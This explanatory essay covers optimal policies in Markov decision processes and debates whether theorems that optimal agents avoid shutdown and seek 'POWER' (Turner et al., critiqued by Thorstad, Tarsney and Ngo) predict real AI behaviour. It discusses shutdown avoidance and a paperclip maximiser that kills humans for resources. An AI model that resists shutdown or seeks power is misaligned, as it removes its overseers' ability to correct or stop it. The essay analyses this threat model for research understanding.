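# Can optimal policies for complex real-world environments be computed or characterised, and what do they tell us about real AI systems?

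## What an optimal policy is, and what it would mean to know one

An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns at least as much reward, on average, as any other rule could earn in the same environment. Operations researchers have long used the idea to plan stock and investment, and it is basic to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An ordinary computer can find an optimal policy for a small problem in moments, but nobody has one for an environment anything like the size of the real world. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some prove theorems about optimal policies to learn what very capable AI systems would tend to do, while others reply that nobody will ever build a system that these theorems describe. Much of this disagreement depends on what it would mean to "know" an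 optimal policy.

### Agents, rewards and policies

The standard setting consists of an agent and an environment. The agent makes the choices, and could be a program, a robot or a firm. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives an imaginary run in which an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 units and lands in state 15. Later it returns to state 65 and takes action 2 again, but receives 5 units and lands in state 44. The same action in the same state can have different outcomes, but the probabilities of those outcomes stay fixed.

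A Markov decision process (MDP) formalises this picture. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward function R(s, a). P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the numerical reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. In a plain MDP, the agent always sees the current state.

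A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts with the most general kind, in which the action can depend on the whole history of states and actions so far and can be chosen at random (e.g. "left with probability 0.3").

Rewards that continue forever can add up to infinity, so most of the theory multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret γ as an interest rate, the probability of surviving another step, or simply a trick to keep the sum finite. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

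### The Bellman equation

Write V(s) for the value of state s to an agent that acts as well as possible. The Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is then

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: the value of a state is what the best available action yields, counting its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever it leads. Behind the equation lies what Bellman called the principle of optimality. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts it, whatever the first decision was, the decisions that remain must themselves be optimal for the state it led to. A long plan therefore breaks up into single choices.

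Every finite MDP with discounting has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and always picks the same action in that state. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) credits this result to Bellman's 1957 book, while the economics survey credits the existence proof to the statistician David Blackwell.

In Grand-Clément's version of the argument, the right-hand side of the equation is a procedure that turns one guess at the values into another. Applying it to two different guesses multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so repeating it drives every starting guess towards the same set of values, the equation's only solution. No rival can beat the policy that picks a maximising action in each state, even if the rival has a perfect memory or acts randomly. Suppose the rival acts for one step and then collects the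 solution's value for the state it has reached. It cannot beat the maximum, because the maximum already covers every action it could have taken. The same reasoning works for any number of steps, and as that number grows, discounting shrinks the value of whatever comes afterwards towards zero.

The theorem allows more than one optimal policy, which is why Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy. The optimal values are unique, but there are often several optimal policies. When two actions are equally good, an optimal policy can choose either or any mixture of them. A policy can also choose bad actions in states that the agent never reaches and still be optimal.

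### An example with two states

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B. In A the agent can stay and receive a reward of 1, or leave for B and receive 0 for that step. Once in B, it receives 2 at every step and can never return to A. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

A reward of r at every step for ever is worth r/(1 − γ), so B is worth 2/0.1 = 20 and staying in A for ever is worth 1/0.1 = 10. Leaving A gives no immediate reward but reaches B one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the agent should leave. The Bellman equation also rules out staying for a while before leaving. With V(A) = 18, staying for one step and then acting optimally is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is less than 18.

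For a general discount factor γ, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and leaving is worth 2γ/(1 − γ). Leaving is better exactly when 2γ > 1, which means γ > 0.5. At γ = 0.5, both are worth 2, so every policy is optimal.

### Computing, writing down, characterising

To *compute* an optimal policy is to have an algorithm that produces the best action in one stated environment. Value iteration, the simplest such algorithm, starts with a guess of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In the example, staying has the higher value in the first round (1 against 0) and the second (1.9 against 1.8), but leaving has the higher value from the third onwards (3.42 against 2.71 in that round). After fifty rounds, the values are within about 0.1 of their true values. This gives the best action for γ = 0.9, but finding it for γ = 0.4 would require another run.

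Writing down an optimal policy means listing an action for every state. Here that takes a table with two rows, and the row for B is trivial because B offers no choice. The table grows quickly in larger problems. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe its world: a location with five possible values, tidiness with five levels, and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone has asked for coffee. Together they give 400 states, and thirty more yes-or-no facts would raise that to about 430 billion. An algorithm that works out an action only for the current state can sometimes avoid the table, so an agent may be able to compute each move as it comes even when the full policy is too long to write down.

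*Characterising* optimal policies means proving something about them, usually across a whole family of environments. The rule "leave whenever the discount factor exceeds one half" covers infinitely many environments. If staying pays a and B pays b, both positive, the rule generalises to "leave whenever γb exceeds a". Grand-Clément gives a similar example with chance, in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so the best choice changes at p = 1/2. A characterisation can also be a test that a candidate policy must pass. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that a policy with one fixed action per state is optimal if and only if its values satisfy the Bellman equation. "Always stay" fails this test at γ = 0.9, because it gives A the value 10 while the right-hand side of the equation is 18.

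We can have the last kind of knowledge without the others. Suppose B is replaced with a maze of a trillion rooms, and we know only that every step inside gives a reward of at least 2. Perhaps nobody could compute the best route through the maze, let alone write it down. Yet at γ = 0.9 every optimal policy leaves A at once, because rewards of at least 2 per step make the maze worth at least 20. Conversely, a finished table of 430 billion rows could be correct in every entry and reveal no pattern that carries over to another environment.

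Sceptics who object that no one can know the optimal policy for the real world usually mean that no one can compute it or write it down. When theorists reply that one can prove things about optimal policies, they are talking about characterising them, so both sides may be right. They can still disagree about whether we can learn anything useful about real systems from those provable properties, which is a separate question from whether we have enough computing power to find the policy.

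### Optimal for which model, and for which reward?

A policy is optimal only for a particular model of an environment and a particular reward function, and small changes to either can change which policy is optimal. Suppose B has a 10 per cent chance, after each step, of collapsing into a state that gives no reward from then on. Leaving A is then worth about 9.5 at γ = 0.9, and the agent should stay. If its designers left the collapse out of the model, the agent would leave A, which is optimal in the model but worse than staying in the real environment. However, Grand-Clément points out that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

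The optimal policy depends on how rewards are added up over time, even when the model and the rewards are fixed. Kaelbling and colleagues built a small environment with three opening actions. If only the next five steps count, the actions earn 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With endless steps and a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best, although the third has the highest long-run average reward. With a discount factor of 0.2, the first is best again.

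The Markov assumption is also the modeller's choice, since, as Boutilier and colleagues note, it is a property of the model rather than the system. If last week's events affect tomorrow's, the modeller can often restore the Markov property by including last week's events in the state, though this increases the number of states. "The optimal policy for the real world" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the states, rewards and time horizon.

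### Near-optimal policies, hidden states and approximation

Few people require the exact optimum. A policy is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, if its expected total is within a stated amount ε of the best possible. Littman and colleagues require this to hold from every starting state. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to leave A has an expected total of about 17.3, which is within 1 of the optimum.

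However, a policy can earn almost as much reward as the optimal policy and behave very differently. At γ = 0.51, leaving is worth about 2.08 and staying for ever about 2.04. The optimal policy leaves at once, while a policy that never leaves loses only 0.04. A theorem about what optimal policies do can therefore fail for policies that are almost as good, unless it also gives the size of the gap in reward.

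Real agents also rarely see the full state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations to the model, with the probability of each one given the last action and the state it led to. The office robot of Boutilier and colleagues can check for mail only in the mailroom, where its sensor reports mail 92 per cent of the time when mail is waiting and 5 per cent of the time when there is none. Anywhere else, the sensor always reports no mail. The robot's policy has to choose actions based on past observations and actions, and one way to summarise that history is to keep an updated probability for each possible state. If the robot is in the mailroom and starts with a 50 per cent probability that mail is waiting, a report of mail raises it to about 95 per cent.

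In an MDP, a single policy without memory is best from every state at once. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that this is not true in general of POMDPs, where the agent cannot observe the state directly. For example, if two rooms look the same but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, a fixed rule based only on how the room looks cannot be best for both.

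An environment's size can also make an optimal policy hard to find. The classical theory of reinforcement learning, as Kaelbling and colleagues say, assumes that a computer can list every state and hold the list in memory. When it can't, engineers use function approximation. Instead of storing a separate entry for each state, they train a model such as a neural network, which has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states and can generalise to states that weren't in its training. The network may be unable to represent an optimal policy, and even if it can, training may not find it.

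Researchers disagree about how to respond to this gap between the definition of an optimal policy and what real machines can do. Some still study optimal policies, because they think training pushes systems towards high reward and optimal behaviour is easier to reason about than suboptimal behaviour. Others would set them aside, because they think an optimal policy for an environment as complex as the real world resembles nothing that a finite machine could learn or run. Still others want a theory of limited agents instead, such as a theory of the best program that a given computer can run in a given environment.

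## The case for studying optimal behaviour

Researchers who prove theorems about optimal policies don't expect anyone to build an optimal agent. Alex Turner, who led the best-known work of this kind, argued that optimal behaviour is the simplest case to understand, that training pushes systems towards it, and that understanding it lets us rule out some of the things a capable system might do. Turner now agrees with his critic Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, but his original arguments are still the best case for the approach.

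### Why start with the optimum?

A realistic theory would cover agents that fall short of the optimum and see only part of their environment. Turner thought such a theory was strictly harder to build than a theory of optimal policies, and that anyone who couldn't explain what optimal agents do had little hope of explaining what nearly optimal ones do. An optimal policy has to pick a maximising action in every state it reaches, whereas a policy that may lose a little reward can depart from those actions in many ways. Scientists often solve the easier problem first, and Turner argued that one can start with an idealised model of agents and then ask which features of real agents matter enough to add.

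Designers also aim at the optimum when they train a system. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy given enough time. Turner conceded that the proofs he had in mind cover only tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for each state and which nobody uses for serious applications, but he still put the burden of proof on designers. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera shows no dirt. An optimal policy might be to cover the camera. The designers may be right that the robot will never learn to do this, but the safety of their design then depends on that prediction, and they need to give a reason to believe it.

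We can also rule out some actions by a very capable agent without predicting what it will do instead. If we can think of a policy that achieves the agent's goal better than another, a superintelligence can too, so it won't follow the worse one. For example, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips wouldn't keep humans alive to trade with them, because killing them and taking their resources would yield more paperclips. Similarly, a novice can be confident that a chess champion won't walk into checkmate in two moves, without knowing how the champion will open.

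Turner applied this reasoning to shutdown. Suppose a model of the world represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. For most reward functions, some other state the agent can reach offers more reward, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown. Theorems can establish this for optimal agents. The argument extends to merely competent agents because we can easily see that staying on would earn more reward, so a competent agent can see it too.

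### Visits and power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. Stephen Omohundro put forward a version of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom another in 2012. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker suspected that people who worried about machines seeking power were projecting human instincts onto them.

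In an early formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent decides how to allocate resources among the separate regions of its world. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how the resources used at one step generate new ones at the next. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a model with such specific rules can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

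*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; finished paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021) covers a more general setting, allowing any MDP with finitely many states and actions. It analyses what optimal policies do across many reward functions instead of fixing one.

To separate what the agent can do from what it earns by doing it, they describe each policy by how often it visits each state. The visit distribution of a policy, starting from state s, gives every state s′ the number

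f(s′) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in s′ at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is a count of visits in which later visits weigh less. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of the policy is the sum of f(s′) · R(s′) over all states. In the earlier example with states A and B, at γ = 0.9, staying in A for ever amounts to 10 discounted visits to A and none to B, while leaving at once amounts to 1 visit to A and 9 to B. With a reward of 1 in A and 2 in B, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 1 + 18 = 19. (Leaving was worth 18 before because the agent received nothing for the step on which it left.) With the rewards the other way round, staying is worth 20 and leaving 11. The visits are the same in both cases, so the set of all available visit distributions is a record of the agent's options that doesn't depend on its goals.

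Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into something like a reward per step, which keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1.

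Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. From B, the agent can only stay in B, so its optimal value is R(B)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(B) and multiplying by the factor leaves R(B), which averages 1/2, so B has POWER 1/2. From A, the agent can get the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, so A has POWER 2/3. If the agent can settle in any of n states, all one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1), which is 0.8 for four states and 0.99 for ninety-nine.

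An action is power-seeking in this sense if it leads on average to states with more POWER than an alternative would. For example, an agent that can still go through either of two doors has more POWER than one that has already gone through one of them. This definition doesn't involve other people or control over them.

### What "most reward functions" means

The figures above depend on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only the reward function that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most" that would hold whatever one believed about the agent's goals.

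They solved this by counting permutations, the different ways of assigning a reward function's values to states. Going right tends to be optimal over going left if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour right as favour left. They compare this to an election in which each permutation counts as one vote.

Suppose an agent has four exits from its starting state. One leads to shutdown, and the other three lead to different places where it can stay forever. If the four end states have the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of these, because the other three rewards can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The agent does best by shutting down in those 6 cases and by avoiding shutdown in the other 18. Any discount factor above zero gives the same result, because every exit takes one step. So do any four different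 rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 1,000, because the best exit depends only on which end state has the largest reward.

To infer from this that a real system has a 75 per cent chance of avoiding shutdown, we would have to assume that every assignment is equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that some may be likelier than others in practice.

### The theorems on options

In larger environments we can't list the orderings by hand, so the proofs use symmetry. In Turner and colleagues' main example, the agent starts in a state from which it can shut down, enter the left-hand room or enter the right-hand room, and it can't go back. Each room has a lower and an upper state. The agent can stay in either state of the right-hand room, but in the left-hand room it can stay only in the lower state, and if it goes up it has to come down again.

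From the lower state on the left, the agent can stay put or keep going up and down. From the lower state on the right, it can do either of these, or go up and stay there. If we swap the labels of the two rooms, everything the agent can do on the left becomes something it can do on the right, so the larger set of options is said to "contain a copy" of the smaller one. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of the lower right state is 2/3 and that of shutdown is 1/2. The POWER of the lower left state is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because the agent can collect a high reward in the upper left state only every other step.

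Suppose a reward function makes the left strictly better, for example by giving 1 to both states on the left and 0 to everything else. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms then makes the right strictly better. Each reward function that favours the left can be paired in this way with a different one that favours the right, so those favouring the left can never outnumber those favouring the right. The right can have more, because it has an extra option that is sometimes the best of all.

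One theorem generalises this to POWER. If the options at state X contain a copy of the options at state Y, then for every discount factor, X has at least as much POWER as Y for most distributions of reward functions, in the voting sense of "most". By a second theorem, going right tends to be optimal if the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left and the agent can reach the states in question only through one of those two actions.

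When an environment doesn't meet these conditions, an action that seeks more POWER can fail to be optimal more often than the alternative. In the example with A and B, staying in A seeks more POWER because it keeps both options open, while leaving gives one up. But if we assign A and B two different rewards at random, leaving is optimal half the time, because an agent that already knows it wants to be in B gains nothing from keeping A available. Turner and colleagues construct a stronger case in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east to one with POWER 2/3, but with random rewards north is optimal only a third of the time and north-east two thirds. The two measures can differ because POWER averages how much reward an agent could earn, while the vote counts how often an action is optimal.

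Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments. Their results on shutdown therefore use a weaker requirement and a more patient agent, which maximises only its average reward over an endless run. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. If it can reach at least three states in which it could stay for ever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Shutdown is one such state, and the agent can't reach any other state from it, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

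In one Pac-Man position, going left leads to a ghost and a "game over" state, while the other directions leave open thousands of ways for the game to continue. Suppose the maze and ghosts stay the same, but the usual scoring is replaced by an arbitrary assignment of rewards to states. For most such assignments, it is better not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the real Pac-Man score. This result is about where agents settle. A robot in a room tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of the floor, but it may well cross the centre.

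### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

People who worry that AI systems could disempower humanity often appeal to instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they need a much stronger version of it than the theorems provide. Power might help an agent achieve its goals without the agent being likely to pursue it, and an agent might pursue some power but not enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit.

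Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. They prove results about shutdown, but in the usual argument resistance to shutdown comes in later, to answer the objection that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over. Resistance to shutdown doesn't explain why the system would try to take over. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad finds little support for this in the theorems. An agent that likes to keep its options open might have reason to leave humanity alone, since, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options. And an agent can seek POWER in the technical sense to be in the best position to save the whales.

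The objection defeats any direct inference from the theorems to human disempowerment, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. But the result about shutdown is more interesting than Thorstad allows. He treats shutdown avoidance as a claim about agents whose goals would already be catastrophic for humanity if achieved, whereas the theorems apply to reward functions of every kind, including mundane ones. If a system with a modest but slightly wrong goal resisted correction, its designers would have a serious problem even if the system had no aim of controlling people.

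### Does the count measure anything?

Thorstad also attacks the method of counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states where the agent can move between any two states in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room, and by the theorem on actions the agent now tends to enter Dreamland.

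If we replace shutdown, one of the agent's four exits, with ten connected dream states, and the agent can stay in any of them, it has thirteen places to settle, including the three ordinary end states. A patient agent now retires to Dreamland for about 77 per cent of reward orderings, because the highest reward falls there in 10 out of 13. It accepted shutdown for only 25 per cent. The outside world has not changed, and whether the agent shuts down or retires to Dreamland, it withdraws from the world and does no harm.

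Thorstad presents this as a dilemma about whether the threat is durable, meaning hard to fix. If real agents would behave like the agent in the counting argument, then we could make them safe by teaching them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because an intelligent agent would notice that sheep-counting states are much alike and value them all about equally, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour, and we can't infer much from a model's representing shutdown as a single state.

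Dreamland is a correct application of the mathematics, so it doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong. The problem is that the result depends heavily on which states the modeller treats as separate. Suppose an agent gives all ten dream states the same reward. If we then shuffle rewards only among the four things it distinguishes, Dreamland comes top in one case out of four, as shutdown did. Grouping states in this way can also weaken the original result. If an agent saw no difference between the three ordinary end states, it would have only two things to compare and would shut down in half the cases.

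A defender of the theorems could reply that the outside world contains many more differences that a goal might depend on than the inside of an idle computer does. That is plausible, since most of the goals anyone would give an AI system concern things like factories, patients or software, and few concern what happens inside an idle computer. But this reply depends on a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed not to need such a claim.

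A further objection is that permutations are, in Thorstad's terms, motivationally inert, because an agent acts on its own values and not on a rearrangement of them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the states in the left-hand room at 2 and those in the right-hand room at 1. It shuts down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state on the right gives us an agent that goes right, but the original agent still shuts down. The number of such permutations could matter only if the agent might easily have had the rearranged values, and Thorstad doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it is no accident that he doesn't have these the other way round. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but that doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

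To show that AI systems can also learn sensible values, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a system that answers an ethics question correctly may still act differently when carrying out a task. But his logical point doesn't depend on this example. We can use a count of reward functions as a forecast only if we add some account of how training selects among them.

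Turner and colleagues wrote that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking. They acknowledged that we do have other information, because designers try to specify good rewards, but added that it may still be hard to find reward functions without bad incentives. On this reading, the theorems describe the default that designers have to avoid, and how well they can avoid it is an empirical question.

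### Power without a reward function

Tarsney, also a philosopher, tries to save what is right in the idea of instrumental convergence after criticism from Gallow and from an earlier paper by Thorstad. He replaces the MDP, in which rewards add up step by step, with decision trees, in which a series of choices and chance events leads to one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility and maximises its expected utility. Each plan gives a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

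Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random to represent complete ignorance of its goals. He assumes that any assignment of utilities is as likely as any rearrangement of it, that no region of possible utilities has zero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He assumes nothing else about the distribution, and asks how such an agent would choose between a more powerful position and a less powerful one. The answer depends on what "wider range" means.

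| The more powerful position offers | A random agent |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and some more | is more likely to choose it |
| lotteries that extend the other's range in every direction | chooses it with probability 1 |
| every lottery the other offers, and some more, once we swap the names of outcomes | is at least as likely to choose it, and sometimes no more likely |
| lotteries that extend the other's range in every direction, once we swap the names of outcomes | is more likely to choose it |

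Agents lean towards extra lotteries because they can ignore the ones they don't want. Tarsney admits that the proof is elementary but thinks the result has consequences. An agent that gains from a stronger position may accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there. With a little idealisation, the result also covers survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could have had the same lottery by doing nothing. Information is similar, because an agent can always act as though it hadn't learned anything.

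This version of the argument avoids the problem with Dreamland because it compares two sets of lotteries directly, without counting states, and a surviving agent could also count sheep if it wanted. But it assumes that the agent regards idleness and destruction as the same outcome. If the agent cares whether it is running, survival no longer includes everything that destruction offers. The argument also requires one option to include everything in another. Real options will rarely meet this requirement since, as Tarsney says, nearly every choice closes off some possibilities that another would have left open.

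Swapping the names of outcomes lets us compare more situations, but it weakens the conclusion. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the names of outcomes 1 and 2, the upper lottery becomes the first of the two lower ones, so going down brings more power in this sense. But any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, any agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. Both kinds of agent would go the same way if going down offered only the first lottery, so the extra option doesn't make going down more likely.

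Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

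So he concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction. It would be most useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that could get absolute power, or something close to it. Whatever an agent wants, it can do no better than to be able to bring about any outcome with certainty. Most agents would therefore find such a position tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to risk or give up too much to get it. If future AI systems instead live in a world of many competing powers, as people do now, then trying to gain power involves risks and sacrifices, and we can learn little from the theorems about whether a system would try.

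Tarsney avoids claiming that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, so the objection about permutations applies to his argument too. Agents can also have power, in his sense, without competing for it. If friends are ordering a pizza together and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and neither will give way.

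### From optimal agents to capable ones

Turner and colleagues wrote that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expected their main conclusions to hold in these cases too but did not prove it, and they said that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Some facts about optimal policies don't carry over to real agents. Turner gave the example of a universe whose laws grant godlike power to any agent that performs some extremely complicated series of actions. Nearly every optimal policy would perform the series, but no real agent would be likely to stumble on it. Turner and colleagues give a less fanciful example in an appendix. An agent with an astronomical number of actions can go left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to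 another. The right has three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions lead to the third. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a patient optimal agent has POWER 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find the two special actions, so for that agent the right is worth 1/2 and the left is the more powerful position.

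A theorem about optimal policies is relevant to a real agent only to the extent that the agent can find the options the theorem counts. This is easier for shutdown avoidance than for most behaviour, because the agent only has to find a way to stay on and one outcome it prefers to being off. But the agent must also plan around its own shutdown, and training must have given it a goal that shutdown would frustrate, and neither condition follows from the mathematics.

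The theorems show that an agent need not fear death or want control to avoid shutdown, which answers the charge of anthropomorphism. In an environment with the right symmetries, it is enough that the agent can reach more outcomes while running than after shutdown, and that it optimises for one of them. But the theorems don't give the probability that any trained system will behave this way. To estimate that, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce and how good the system is at finding ways to pursue them.

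## The case that optimal policies mislead about real agents

Richard Ngo thinks that optimal policies and trained agents are so different that studying one can mislead us about the other. He argued this to Turner in an online exchange about the power-seeking theorems. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that Ngo had been right. Turner also later criticised a related assumption, that agents trained on reward will come to want reward.

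### Cheat sheets and skills

Ngo claims that the optimal policy in anything like the real world is "absurdly, impossibly complex" and needs infinite compute. Such a policy gives the best response to every possible situation, however much calculation that takes, whereas any agent we can build has to ignore most possibilities and stop thinking when time runs out. Ngo illustrates the contrast with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. He calls this brute-force search, which he says differs from intelligence and looks the same only in the infinite limit.

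He makes the same complaint about optimal policies in the form of tables. A table of perfect actions is a cheat sheet, and it resembles skill only in very simple cases. For example, a child who has memorised every product up to 10 × 10 will do as well on a test of small numbers as a child who knows how to multiply. But for pairs of twenty-digit numbers, the table would need about 10^40 entries, while the method still fits on a page. Someone who uses the method will also sometimes forget to carry a digit, especially in long calculations, and we can't learn this from the table because all its answers are correct.

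Ngo also asks what the optimal policy for humans would be, that is, the arrangement of neurons that is best for reproductive fitness. People with that arrangement would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, but this doesn't help us predict or change what actual people do. The example is a good one because evolution selected for fitness over a very long time. Real people share some features with the ideal, such as eating when they are short of food. But we know which features they share only because we have already observed people. With a future AI system, we would have to predict which features it shares with the optimal policy before observing it.

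Ngo thought Turner undermined most of his argument from convergence proofs by admitting that they cover only tabular algorithms. Almost none of the interesting theoretical results hold under function approximation, so almost none of the agents people care about have a convergence proof. Everyone would prefer an algorithm that works, even without a proof, to one that has a proof but doesn't work.

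Even the standard tabular proofs for learning by trial and error require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The office robot with thirty extra yes-or-no facts has about 430 billion states, so visiting each once, at one per second, would take more than 13,000 years.

### Blockhead

Ngo compares these models to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Its programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of a certain length in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the one so far and sends the next reply in it. It would pass as an intelligent person, but Block argued that it has no more intelligence than a jukebox. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

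Nobody could build Blockhead, because there are about 10^143 ways to fill a 100-character message with letters and spaces, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Ngo says that most of his colleagues would roll their eyes at anyone who used Blockhead to draw conclusions about intelligence, yet they rely on abstractions just as far removed from reality.

The comparison is fair as far as mechanism goes, since both Blockhead and a table of optimal actions assume that someone has already done all the hard work, and neither shows how a machine of ordinary size could do it. But Block could use an impossible example because he was asking what the word "intelligent" means, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Forecasting what real systems will do, however, requires a model that resembles them in the relevant respects.

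However, Block's argument is about whether a machine thinks, while the power-seeking theorems are about what an agent does. If a lookup table and a thinking agent act identically, anything we prove about the actions of one is true of the other. If they avoid shutdown, for example, they are equally hard to switch off. So Ngo's conclusion requires a difference in behaviour as well as in mechanism. There may be one, because although Block stipulated that his machine talks like a person, nothing guarantees that an optimal policy acts like any system that training has produced.

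### The spherical cow

Turner compared the dispute to the joke about a physicist who models a cow as a sphere. In this analogy, he was explaining how spherical cows roll downhill, and Ngo was objecting that real cows aren't spheres. Turner thought it better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences matter than to tell people not to think about spheres at all.

Ngo replied that a simple model isn't necessarily useful. He gave behaviourism and statistical learning theory as examples of simplifications that left the people who studied them with a worse understanding than before. In his version of the spherical-cow joke, Turner's method could make the cow a sphere only by giving it infinite weight, so the apparent prediction that it would roll downhill was really a prediction that it would collapse into a black hole and swallow the hill.

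Physicists can use the sphere because they have reason to think small departures from it have small effects. A slightly dented ball rolls much like a perfect one. But a nearly optimal policy doesn't necessarily behave like the optimal one. It can earn almost as much reward and do the opposite, as in the two-state example at γ = 0.51.

Turner's best answer was to measure what a particular algorithm achieves instead of what is optimal. Let A(M, R) be the policy that algorithm A produces for environment M and reward function R. We can then replace the optimal value in the definition of power with the value of that policy and average over reward functions as before:

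E[ value of A(M, R) from state s, under reward function R ].

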